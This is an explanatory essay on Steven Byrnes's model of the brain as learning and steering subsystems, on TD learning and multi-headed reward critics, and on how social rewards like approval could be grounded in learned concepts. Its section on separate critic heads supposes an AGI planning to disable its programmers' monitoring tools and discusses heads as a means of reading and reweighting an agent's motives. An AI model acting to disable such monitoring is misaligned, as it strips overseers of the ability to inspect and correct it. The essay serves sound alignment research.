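# Social reward predictors whose training signal depends on learned concepts

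## Rewards, critics and a two-part model of the brain

Reinforcement learning is the study of how animals and artificial agents learn from reward, a number that an agent receives from moment to moment and that makes it more or less inclined to repeat what led up to it. Some rewards have an obvious physical source. When a person tastes something sweet, sugars bind to a receptor protein on cells of the tongue, and nerves run from there to a fixed relay in the brainstem. Most people also find the thought "she now thinks well of me" rewarding, although no receptor detects it. That thought can come from a smile, a letter, a rumour or an unexpected invitation, which share nothing that a sense organ could pick out.

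Reinforcement-learning agents usually learn to predict reward. A designer could split that prediction into several outputs, so that people could see whether food or applause makes a plan attractive. Each output is a *critic head*, and the quantity it predicts, which is computed by fixed, built-in circuitry, is an *innate signal*. A sensor determines what a sweetness head predicts, but the innate signal for an approval head probably depends on what the agent has learned about other minds, and that learning may be odd or mistaken. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to read an agent's motives from its reward predictors. Can an outsider still infer from the approval head what the agent is drawn to? And what would stop the agent's own learning from corrupting that head?

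Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has made the fullest attempt at an answer. He starts from the human brain, where social rewards evidently exist, and asks what mechanisms could produce them. Much of his proposal is conjecture, and all of it rests on a model of the brain described using terms from reinforcement learning.

### Reward, value and temporal-difference learning

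A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions. A *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onward, usually with distant reward counting for less. In an actor-critic system, one learned component, the *actor*, holds the policy, and another, the *critic*, estimates the value function. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. *Model-based* reinforcement learning adds a learned model of how the world responds to actions. The agent can then use the model to predict the result of a plan and the critic to score that result before acting.

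A critic has to forecast long-run reward without waiting for the long run to end. Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) manages this by correcting each estimate against the one that follows it:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α · ( rₜ₊₁ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) )

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, and V(sₜ) is the critic's current estimate of its value. The reward on the next step is rₜ₊₁, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the estimate for the situation the agent then reaches. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The quantity in the outer parentheses is the TD error, and the learning rate α sets how much of it each update removes. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right".

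Suppose a light always precedes a squirt of juice worth 1, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. On the first trial V(light) is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 and V(light) rises to 0.5. It rises to 0.75 on the second trial and approaches 1 over later trials. Once V(light) is close to 1, the juice produces almost no error. The light, which the animal could not foresee, produces an error of nearly 1 because the predicted reward rises from 0 to nearly 1 before any juice arrives. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about −1.

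Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence?* describes recordings from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz. Once the monkeys had learned that a visual cue preceded a treat, the extra dopamine came at the cue instead of at the treat. When the experimenters withheld the treat, the neurons' firing fell below its background rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, then postdocs at the Salk Institute, recognised the TD error in these recordings.

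The update takes the reward r as given, wherever it came from, so a critic learns to predict a miscalculated reward as readily as a correct one. Reward is part of the critic's *ground truth*, which here means the value a predictor learns to match, whether or not that value reflects something true about the world.

### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes published his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in 2022 and revised much of it in January 2026. Its third post, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain by whether a part has to learn before it is useful. The *Learning Subsystem* comprises the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, cerebellum, amygdala and some smaller areas, which together make up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The *Steering Subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies its logic.

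For the contents of the Steering Subsystem Byrnes borrows a programmers' term, "business logic": code that carries out specific practical requirements. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, slowing growth and dulling pain. Some of these rules act on the body directly. Others send training signals upwards, and reward is the most important of these. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may run similar learning algorithms, on this view, and still end up with very different skills, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards things like social standing. (Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.)

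The Learning Subsystem "learns from scratch", which *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* defines to mean that early in life its outputs help the animal no more than chance would, as with a neural network that starts from random weights. This is compatible with a great deal of innate structure, such as learning rules, large-scale wiring, and learning rates that vary by region and age. It is also compatible with innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but doesn't know how to produce one. A learning algorithm could find a good song by trial and error, and the song would still count as instinctive.

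The cortex learns a *world model*, the agent's representation of its surroundings, itself and other people, by predicting incoming sensations and revising the model when the predictions fail. The model's entries are unlabelled. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the made-up example "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One pattern may stand for spiders and another for a friend's good opinion, but which neurons represent which concept depends on the individual's experience. The genome therefore cannot specify a connection from "my friend approves" to a reward circuit. Byrnes treats this difficulty as the central puzzle of social instinct in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. A programmer inspecting an artificial world model of this kind would also find unlabelled entries.

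Sweetness doesn't raise this puzzle because the Steering Subsystem has its own senses. Taste signals go to the gustatory cortex, which learns, and also to the gustatory nucleus of the medulla, which is part of the brainstem. Visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark, expanding blob overhead, often a diving bird, and triggers running without using learned concepts.

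### The short-term predictor

A fixed circuit cannot look up a concept in the world model, but a learned connection can grow from the concept to the circuit if something trains it. Byrnes's candidate for this connection is the *short-term predictor*, a small supervised learner. He introduces it in *The short-term predictor* with the example of a golfer. Someone yells "Fore!", and half a second later a ball very often hits the golfer in the face. After enough repetitions, the golfer flinches involuntarily at the shout.

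The predictor has three parts. Its *context* is all the information that reaches it, including the shout, the sight of a swinging club, the knowledge that one is playing golf, and many irrelevant details. Its *output* is the signal it sends, here a command to flinch. Its *supervisor* is a signal that arrives a moment later, triggered here by the ball's impact, and provides the correct output. Machine-learning researchers would call these the model's input, output and label.

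In a toy version, the circuit tracks which context lines tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor, and strengthens their connections to the output. Synapses could do this by changing strength according to the relative timing of activity in the context, output and supervisor neurons. Such a circuit learns faster than one trained on reward, because the supervisor provides the correct output, while reward only indicates how good the circuit's own output was.

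Evolution could instead have hardwired the flinch to any rapidly growing blob in the field of view, and perhaps it did that too. A hardwired flinch works from birth, whereas the predictor has to learn from some blows first. But the predictor's context includes the world model, so it can come to respond to learned patterns such as "this is the cave where I bump my head" without anyone having labelled them.

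Byrnes conjectures that the striatum and neighbouring areas hold many of these predictors, which he also calls *thought assessors*. Each links the world model to one Steering Subsystem signal, such as pain in the arm, goosebumps, the stress hormone cortisol or eating. One of them predicts *valence*, roughly how good or bad the current thought or plan is, and serves as the critic.

### Defer-to-predictor mode

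Flinching requires a prediction only a fraction of a second ahead. For longer-range predictions, Byrnes connects the circuit in a loop, so that the predictor's output helps determine its own supervisory signal. His example in *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* is digestive enzyme production, which should begin before food arrives.

A fixed circuit in the Steering Subsystem works like a two-way switch. It is usually in *defer-to-predictor mode*. Without evidence that the predictor is wrong, the circuit sends the predictor's output as its own signal, and the body makes the amount of enzyme that the output specifies. The circuit switches to "override" in two cases. If the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, the circuit signals for more. If production has gone on for a long time and no food has come, it signals for production to stop. In both cases, the predictor's output differs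 from the signal actually sent, and the predictor learns from the difference.

While the circuit defers to the predictor and the context stays the same, the predictor is trained on its own output. The error is zero, so nothing changes, however wrong the output may be. Only overrides provide outside information, and after enough of them the upward and downward corrections roughly balance. When the context changes while the circuit is still deferring, the newer output corrects the older one, much as V(sₜ₊₁) corrects V(sₜ) in the TD update.

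The same loop could sustain motivation. Someone who feels cold thinks of a sweater upstairs and spends thirty seconds fetching it. On the way, the person is no warmer, so the senses provide no evidence that the plan is good. The valence predictor gives a positive output, the Steering Subsystem adopts it, and the person keeps climbing. When the person puts on the sweater, innate circuits for warmth and touch trigger an override. Because the idea of the sweater stayed in mind throughout, learning can link the warmth to that idea in one step, without working back through each moment of the climb.

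The textbook update adds the reward to the next estimate, which makes value a forecast of a sum. In Byrnes's switch, an override replaces the estimate, which makes value a forecast of the next override, whenever it comes. The two forecasts are the same in a game of Go, where the only reward comes at the end, but they differ for a stubbed toe. Forty seconds of pain is not remembered as twice as bad as twenty, which Byrnes takes as evidence for the switch. He suspects that the brain does something between the two and thinks that little in his larger picture depends on this. It would affect how one interprets a critic, though, because a high reading on a switch-type critic gives little information about how long the expected pleasure would last.

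Byrnes finds a possible human example in a story from the therapist David Burns. As a schoolboy afraid of heights, Burns stood terrified on top of a twelve-foot ladder for about fifteen minutes, until the fear suddenly vanished. Afterwards he enjoyed working on ladders. Byrnes suggests that the fear predictor kept firing and the Steering Subsystem kept deferring to it, until some innate circuit forced the body back to its resting state, which retrained the predictor. He calls this "speculation piled on top of speculation", which seems fair, but it illustrates how a predictor might sustain a state for some time without anything in the outside world to support it.

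### What "brain-like AGI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with something like the full range of human abilities. Byrnes uses *brain-like AGI* to mean a hypothetical AGI that works by the same principles of learning and cognition as the human brain. His *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) describes the brain's algorithm as a yet-to-be-invented variation on model-based reinforcement learning. An earlier summary, *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished* (2022), adds that the parts relevant to safety would resemble an actor-critic system whose value function has many dimensions.

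The programmers of such a system would write its reward function, which would play the role of the Steering Subsystem in a person. Byrnes thinks the wrong code would produce an agent callously indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody yet knows what the right code is. He regards today's language models as a different class of algorithm because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation, and he warns against extrapolating from one class to the other.

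### Which parts neuroscientists accept

Most neuroscientists accept that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for particular behaviours. In rodents, experimenters have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that control aggression, parenting and sociability. The TD interpretation of dopamine is standard, though it has rivals. Most neuroscientists also agree that the cerebellum does supervised learning, but not on what supplies the supervisory signal. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum learns to send other neurons' signals slightly early, a theory close to one that Miall and colleagues published in 1993. He has run no simulations, and the idea is not generally accepted.

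Learning from scratch is the contested part, and Byrnes says he finds it hard to tell how mainstream his view is. In what he admits is a caricature, he counts the modeller Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins as agreeing or nearly agreeing with him. He counts the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum as disagreeing, along with most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* is a favourable account of the two-subsystem model by a researcher who had earlier proposed that evolution built many specialised training objectives into the brain.

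This debate is old in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky argued for an innate universal grammar. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Predictive learning* treats the success of language models as having settled it in favour of learning, though it notes that Lan and colleagues (2024) still disagree. That conclusion is premature for brains, because a network that learns grammar from text shows that such learning is possible but not whether infants learn that way.

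Some evidence from newborns supports Byrnes's model. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not yet control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, as the model requires. But researchers still dispute whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, and abilities seen at three months may be learned, since by then an infant has been awake for about four million seconds. Byrnes also cites the wiring of the cerebellum. It has about 50 billion granule cells, which he thinks is far too many for a genome of under a gigabyte to specify each connection, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure. If the connections are random at that scale, the circuits that receive signals through them have to learn what those signals mean. However, most of his confidence comes from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain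 other facts about the mind, which is a weaker reason for outsiders to accept it.

A second dispute concerns motivation. Byrnes traces all human desires, including compassion and the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the Steering Subsystem. He observes that MuZero, a game-playing program, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never begin to fight for justice. He also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, though he concedes that not everyone accepts it. He presents the circuit for defer-to-predictor mode as a toy model, and it has far less experimental support than the dopamine findings.

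The argument about social reward can hold even if the cortex has some innate content. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that evolution might preset a few of a predictor's connections, producing a crude flinch at birth that learning then refines. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, but he grants that it would make learning from scratch false while leaving his main conclusions intact, because nearly all the information in an adult network would still come from learning, and genetically fixed circuits still could not depend on a particular neuron having a particular meaning. Removing the difficulty would take a much stronger finding, such as an inborn representation of another person's approval, in the same place in every brain, that a fixed circuit could read directly.

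## Separate critic heads and what they are meant to show

*Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (Byrnes, 2021) proposes a critic with one output per kind of reward. Its motivating example is an AGI whose programmers find out that it is thinking about how to change its own thinking. The AGI could be planning to disable their monitoring tools, or it could be improving its reasoning in a way they would welcome. An ordinary critic doesn't help them tell which, because it outputs only a single high value in both cases. Byrnes was to some extent reinventing existing work. He called the post brainstorming and asked specialists to tell him if this was so.

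He also wanted a way to change an agent's motives quickly, because programmers who discovered that they had been rewarding an AGI for the wrong thing might not be able to wait months for it to adjust. He imagines an alien altering someone's brain so that being admired is no longer rewarding. After telling a few jokes and feeling nothing when everybody laughs, the person stops telling them. But the person may keep watching football for months, never having realised that being a fan was mostly a way to fit in with friends. A critic that uses TD learning adjusts slowly for a similar reason, since a change in reward spreads back to earlier situations step by step.

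### One value per reward component

Byrnes assumes that total reward is a sum of components that mean different things to the programmer, such as food and approval. Normally the learning algorithm receives only the sum. In his scheme it receives the components separately, and the critic learns a value for each:

**V**(sₜ) ← **V**(sₜ) + α · ( **r**ₜ₊₁ + γ · **V**(sₜ₊₁) − **V**(sₜ) )

Each bold letter stands for a list with one entry per component. The ordinary TD update applies to each entry separately, so the food head learns from food reward and the approval head from approval reward.

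To choose between plans, the agent still needs a single number for each. It gets one by multiplying each head by a weight and adding up the results:

V_total(s) = w₁ · V₁(s) + w₂ · V₂(s) + … + wₙ · Vₙ(s)

The actor needs a single number too, because reward can only make a thought more or less likely to come to mind again. Byrnes therefore leaves policy learning unchanged and trains the actor on the sum of the TD errors. As long as every weight is 1, the agent should behave exactly as it would with an ordinary critic.

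Suppose an agent at a dinner is deciding whether to tell a joke. The food head predicts 0.1, because a cheerful host may offer seconds, the approval head predicts 0.8, and the effort head predicts −0.2. The total is 0.7, so if keeping quiet scores 0, the agent tells the joke. If the joke then wins no approval, but food and effort turn out as predicted, the approval head has an error of −0.8 and the other two have none. With a learning rate of 0.5, the approval head's prediction falls to 0.4 and the total to 0.3. An ordinary critic's prediction would also fall from 0.7 to 0.3, but the change would not show that the error came from approval.

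The first benefit Byrnes hopes for is this kind of attribution. A programmer can see from the original three readings that approval makes the joke attractive, and Byrnes expects this to work no matter how indirectly a plan leads to reward. In the football case, a high approval reading for "watch the match" would reveal a motive the fan had never noticed.

The second benefit is that the programmer can change the weights instantly, without retraining. If the approval weight is set to zero, the joke's original readings add up to 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and keeping quiet scores higher. The change also applies immediately to every other plan that was attractive because of approval, including football. The actor stays the same, however, so the agent will still think of joking and may sometimes joke out of habit. Byrnes thinks this is tolerable because the dangerous plans are the new and clever ones,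 and an agent would almost certainly consult its critic while devising those. The argument is weaker for an agent with many practised routines that it can run without much evaluation.

Byrnes expects the extra heads to add little computation, he guesses a few percent, because twenty outputs instead of one are a small addition to a large neural network. Learning a separate policy for each component would multiply the computation several times over, and he sees little gain in safety from doing so.

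One reader objected that a model-based agent doesn't need any of this, because it can simulate the dinner, see that laughter no longer brings reward, and change its plans immediately. This is true if the agent simulates all the way to the reward. But agents have critics because many plans extend further than they can simulate, and the critic's estimate of the reward beyond that point would still include the old approval reward. Byrnes replied that "model-based" and "model-free" each cover too many different algorithms for the distinction to settle the question.

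### When the heads add up to the total

The heads are only useful for attribution if they add up to the value that actually drives the agent. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the proof, which is short. Write Q^π(s, a) for the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows policy π from then on. If the reward R is a weighted sum of components Rᵢ, then

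Q^π(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ ] = Σᵢ wᵢ · E[ Σₜ γᵗRᵢ ] = Σᵢ wᵢ · Qᵢ^π(s, a)

Here E means the average over everything that might happen under π. The middle step works because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. It also requires every head to use the same discount factor and the same π, which must be the policy the agent actually follows with all its motives combined.

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 how this can fail. In their method, Q-decomposition, each reward component has its own learner, and a central arbiter picks the action with the highest summed value. The problem arises when the learners are trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates each estimate as if the agent's next action will be the best one according to that same estimate. This is reasonable for a single learner, but with several, the arbiter chooses the next action, so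 each learner's estimate is based on an action the agent may not take.

Suppose a guest at a party can sit at a table where the food and the company are each worth 0.7, for a total of 1.4, or go into a hallway. The hallway leads either to a kitchen with food worth 1 and no company, or to a parlour with company worth 1 and no food. Since the guest can't be in both rooms, the hallway is worth 1. But under Q-learning, the food head and the approval head each value the hallway at 1, the first based on going to the kitchen and the second on going to the parlour. These values sum to 2, so the guest leaves a table worth 1.4 for a hallway worth 1.

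Russell and Zimdars named this the "illusion of control", as *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts. They addressed it by updating every head with the next action the arbiter actually chooses, a method called Sarsa. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies the same idea to a robot with a camera. For each reward component, the robot has a map of values over the camera image. It acts at the pixel where the sum of the maps is highest and updates every map from that shared choice.

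The condition on the learning rule matters to someone trying to read the agent's motives, even when the agent behaves well. An approval head trained with the wrong rule would predict how much approval an agent could get if it cared only about approval, which can be far more than this agent will seek or get.

Some of the precursors that readers pointed out to Byrnes don't meet the condition, because their designers had other aims. Horde, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011, runs many small learners, called "demons," in parallel. As *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, each demon estimates the value of its own policy for its own reward, so the estimates need not add up to anything. The Hybrid Reward Architecture of Harm van Seijen and colleagues (2017) is closer to Byrnes's design, with one network and a head for each reward component,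 but its basic version trains each head by Q-learning. Later designers have used split rewards to explain agents' choices to users and to score separate attributes of language models' answers.

The proof also depends on the components being summed. Byrnes suggests that programmers might sometimes prefer to use the minimum of the heads, so that the agent acts only if every head scores the plan favourably. Suppose a plan has two equally likely outcomes, one with food 1 and approval 0, the other with food 0 and approval 1. Both heads output 0.5, so their minimum is also 0.5, although neither outcome provides both food and approval. Making the agent pursue outcomes with a high minimum would require a head trained on the minimum.

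Peter Vamplew and colleagues made the general case for such vector-valued rewards in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a reply to David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, who had argued that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues denied that a single number can account for all of natural intelligence, and argued that an AGI that maximised one would pose an unacceptable risk of unsafe behaviour. Byrnes's proposal is more modest, since his agent still reduces its options to one number before it acts.

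### What the heads describe after reweighting

Setting a weight to zero changes how the agent combines its forecasts, but the forecasts still assume the old policy. Suppose the agent from the dinner gets another invitation. Its heads predict 0.3 for food, 0.8 for approval and −0.5 for effort, mostly from trying to be funny. Setting the approval weight to zero lowers the total from 0.6 to −0.2, so the agent stays at home, which scores 0. But an agent that no longer cares about approval could go, eat and say nothing, and if silence takes no effort, the evening would be worth 0.3. The effort head still includes the effort of telling jokes, which the agent no longer has any reason to tell. Staying at home won't give the agent the experience that would correct this forecast, so it would have to explore or use its world model to work out how the evening would go.

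If the heads are accurate for the old policy, an agent that always picks the action with the highest reweighted total is guaranteed to do at least as well, by the new weights, as it would have done by keeping to the old policy, though not necessarily as well as possible. Staying at home (0) beats going and joking (−0.2), but it isn't the best choice available. Research on *successor features*, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds on this result. Their agent stores forecasts for several old policies, scores the actions in all of them under the new weights, and takes the action with the highest score. A commenter told Byrnes that this was exactly a multi-dimensional value function without multi-dimensional policy learning.

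So the change is instant, as Byrnes promises, but it only improves on the old behaviour, and the agent still has to learn the best behaviour for its new motives. The immediate improvement may be enough for a programmer who wants to stop a harmful motive from driving new plans.

### Salt-starved rats

In August 2021 Byrnes added in a note to his proposal that he had come to think the human brain does "more-or-less exactly" what he had described. The best-known evidence that animals can reweight a reward instantly comes from an experiment with very salty water.

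Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted twelve rats with tubes that delivered liquid into their mouths. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound before each dose of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came out before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

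After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the levers came out but no liquid followed. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though strong salt had tasted disgusting every time they had tried it. They showed no more interest in the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third lever. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

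A single TD critic that ignores the body's state cannot produce this. The lever's learned value was negative, and it should have stayed negative until the rat tasted the salt again and liked it. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) explains the result with nearly the same mathematics as Byrnes's proposal. Its model learns a value Vᵢ for each type of reward by the TD update and computes the total value as Σ mᵢVᵢ, where the weight mᵢ reflects the animal's current need. If a salt head outputs 1 when the lever appears, changing its weight from −1 to +1 makes the lever attractive instead of repulsive, with no new learning.

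Millidge and colleagues describe this as instant generalisation of the *optimal* value function, but the dinner invitation shows why that claim is too strong. Their demonstration agent learned its values while wandering at random around a grid of 36 squares, so the reweighted values measure how good it is to wander at random under the new preferences. The rats' task avoids this problem because the liquid arrived whatever the rats did.

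Robinson and Berridge prefer a different account, in which the lever calls up a memory of the salty taste and the brain recalculates that taste's value for the body's current state. In the formula they adopt, a factor κ for that state adds log κ to the remembered value. During training κ is 1, so log κ is zero and the lever stays repulsive. In salt deficiency κ grows until the sum is positive. Neither of the other levers gained value, which suggests that κ must apply specifically to salt, so even this account needs something in the brain that distinguishes salt from other rewards.

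In Byrnes's version, from *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), one or more short-term predictors respond to the lever with a forecast like "salt is coming", whatever state the rat is in. The Steering Subsystem combines this forecast with its own information about sodium and issues a good or bad valence. Byrnes also mentions a more mundane possibility, that the rats had once been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, and an ordinary critic generalised from this. He thinks this is less likely, but notes that it would explain the behaviour without a separate salt predictor.

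### How far ahead the predictors look

Rats often can't reweight more distant plans as quickly, which suggests that brains don't have long-range heads for every reward. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine described experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later tested thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. A long-range thirst head whose weight rose with thirst would have made the lever attractive at once.

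Byrnes attributes the difference to how far the lever press is from the reward. The salty water followed its lever within eight seconds and arrived directly in the mouth, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Balleine's first study of this kind supports him. Rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry kept pressing it almost as much when they were full, but immediately stopped opening the flap to get the food.

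Byrnes concludes that the valence critic predicts far ahead, while most of the hundreds of other thought assessors, which he calls visceral predictors, predict only a short way ahead. He estimates that the valence critic takes up about 20% of the extended striatum in rodents, and each visceral predictor a tiny fraction of a percent. In one of his examples, a man's heart races and he blushes because his crush is about to walk in and ask him out. If she has instead told him to get a proper job first, and two months later he is spell-checking a cover letter, the hope of dating her still motivates him but his heart rate is normal.

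This makes the brain a poorer precedent for the 2021 proposal than Byrnes's note suggested. The proposal was meant to trace a plan's appeal back to its source, however long the route. In the brain as he describes it in 2024, the signal that covers a long route is a single number. An observer could learn from the visceral predictors what the man expects in the next few seconds, but little more about why he is writing the letter.

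Byrnes partly revised this view in January 2026. His original evidence included an anecdote from Dickinson, who ate watermelon in Sicily, later drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning Dickinson went looking for more watermelon and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. But Byrnes realised that after Dickinson gagged on the next piece, just thinking about watermelon would probably have made him nauseous. So some visceral predictors, at least in humans, seem to respond to more than Byrnes had thought, and he has only tentative ideas about why.

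A high reading can also precede an action that does not lead to the predicted outcome. In 1983 Dickinson and a colleague gave rats access to salt water through one door and plain water through another. Pressing a lever opened the salt door for some rats and the plain door for the others, whose salt door opened by itself. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often, at a rate that depended on how much salt water they had encountered during training. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that this expectation made whatever they thought of doing seem like a good idea. If so, an observer reading the salt predictor would have seen a high value just before each press, but would have been wrong to infer that rats in the second group were pressing to get salt.

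### Dopamine neurons and the striatum

Separate heads need separate errors to learn from, so the theory predicts that some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues found only one published experiment that could test this. Its experimenters recorded from a monkey's dopamine neurons while it saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. On reanalysis, some neurons responded most to the pictures for juice and others to those for banana, with a range in between. The data came from 19 neurons in one animal, and the paper calls the test preliminary. The paper also shows that a network can learn separate values even when each neuron carries a mixture of errors, which makes the theory more biologically plausible but harder to refute.

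Larger recordings in mice favour a shared signal. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports that many individual dopamine neurons responded to cues for both food and water, and that the size of the response changed with the animal's state. In 84 neurons from hungry mice, the peak was about three times as high for the food cue as for the water cue. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a similar effect in rats, where the taste of salt pushed dopamine activity below its baseline in normal animals and produced large peaks in salt-deprived ones. In both cases, need has already affected the signal by the time it reaches the dopamine neurons. This would be expected whether the Steering Subsystem combined separate forecasts into a single valence or a single critic took the body's state as one of its inputs.

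The evidence for social reward is thinner. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports two distinct groups of labelled dopamine neurons in rats, one active while the rats socialised and the other while they sought cocaine. Cross, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct subcircuits within the mesolimbic dopamine system encode the salience and valence*, found that one dopamine pathway signals how striking a social encounter is and another whether it is good or bad. This separates two aspects of social reward, but it doesn't show that the brain processes social reward separately from food. None of this work isolates anything as specific as approval.

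Brain imaging in humans seems to be only weak evidence against separate predictors. Keise Izuma and colleagues reported in 2008 that learning of one's own good reputation activated parts of the striatum that overlapped with those active when winning money. They took this as support for a common neural currency. But a scanner averages over many neurons at each point, so two adjacent groups of cells, one for approval and one for money, would look like one active region. Some overlap is also expected on Byrnes's view, since the large valence critic in the striatum should respond to anything the person finds rewarding. Part of the overlap may also come from the choice of measure. *Defining Social Reward*, a review of 384 studies by Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues, found no agreed definition of the term and noted that researchers have often treated increased activity in the striatum as the very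 sign that a social stimulus is rewarding.

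## Why fixed sensory detectors miss approval and suffering

A rat's salt predictor can learn from taste receptors, but no receptor fires when somebody approves of an agent. In Byrnes's example, an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. The remark hurts, but his ears detect only sound, and nearly the same sounds directed at somebody else would not bother him.

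*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* builds an argument on this example. It has four steps:

1. Humans have innate social drives, such as a drive to feel liked or admired, and fixed circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem produce them.
2. These circuits have to respond to facts like Rita's low opinion of Byrnes.
3. The brain represents such facts only in its learned, unlabelled world model, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons should connect to the circuits.
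4. A learning algorithm could find those neurons, but only with a ground truth to learn from, and it isn't obvious what in the brain could compute one.

Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. The cortex is full of symbols (learned concepts), and the Steering Subsystem can't react appropriately without some indication of what they stand for. He repeats the argument in the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, using an insult as the example. His solution relies on brief, involuntary echoes of what other people feel, but the problem would remain if that solution failed.

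### How much a sensor can detect

The difficulty varies with the occasion. The table runs from occasions that need no learned concepts to one that needs nothing else. (An upvote is a click by which a reader of an online forum marks a post as good.)

| Occasion | What reaches the senses | What the person must have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pain from a burn | Heat and tissue damage | Nothing |
| A face | Dark patches in a typical arrangement | Nothing, for a crude detector |
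| Eye contact | Dark irises centred in white | Nothing to detect it, but a good deal to tell a friendly look from a threat |
| A smile | A change in the shape of the mouth and eyes | Whether it is sincere, and whom it is for |
| Praise in a letter | Ink on paper | Reading, the language, and who the writer is |
| Upvotes from strangers | A number on a screen | What the number counts, and that unseen people produced it |
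| Realising that an earlier remark was a compliment | Nothing new | Everything |

Fixed circuits could handle the top rows of the table. But a letter of praise and a letter of complaint may share their paper, handwriting and most of their words. In the last row, taken from Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025), an important person says something confusing, and an hour later the listener realises that it was a compliment and immediately feels rewarded. No sensory detector could respond at that moment, because nothing relevant is reaching the senses.

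Suffering covers a similar range of cases. A fixed circuit might well recognise a scream, because it is a distinctive sound. But people also feel for a friend who is ill in another country, and Byrnes points out that believing the friend is suffering is enough to trigger that feeling.

### Newborns, goslings and mice

Some of the detectors near the top of the table probably exist. In *Seven computations of the social brain*, Molapour, Hagan and colleagues (2021) list newborns' tendency to look at faces and infants' tendency to track other people's gaze among humans' hardwired adaptations. They suggest that gaze tracking evolved together with the highly visible white of the human eye. They also say it remains contentious whether functionally specialised systems underlie such abilities.

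Looking behaviour alone doesn't show where in the brain a detector is. If Blumberg and Adolph are right that the cortex does not yet control eye movements at birth, whatever turns a newborn's eyes towards a face must lie below the cortex. Byrnes believes that the human brainstem contains an eye-contact detector, but gaze following at three or four months is weaker evidence for a detector there, because the infant has had time to learn it.

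Even a crude detector can train a more discerning predictor. Newly hatched goslings follow whatever suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, normally their mother, but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a simple image-processing circuit in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that its signal trains a short-term predictor to respond to the particular sight in front of the bird. After the critical period the training stops for good, leaving the gosling with a predictor that recognises one individual. The genome specifies where the predictor's output goes, so fixed circuits can use it to reward staying close. Byrnes finds this plausible but says he hasn't read the literature on imprinting deeply enough to know if it is correct.

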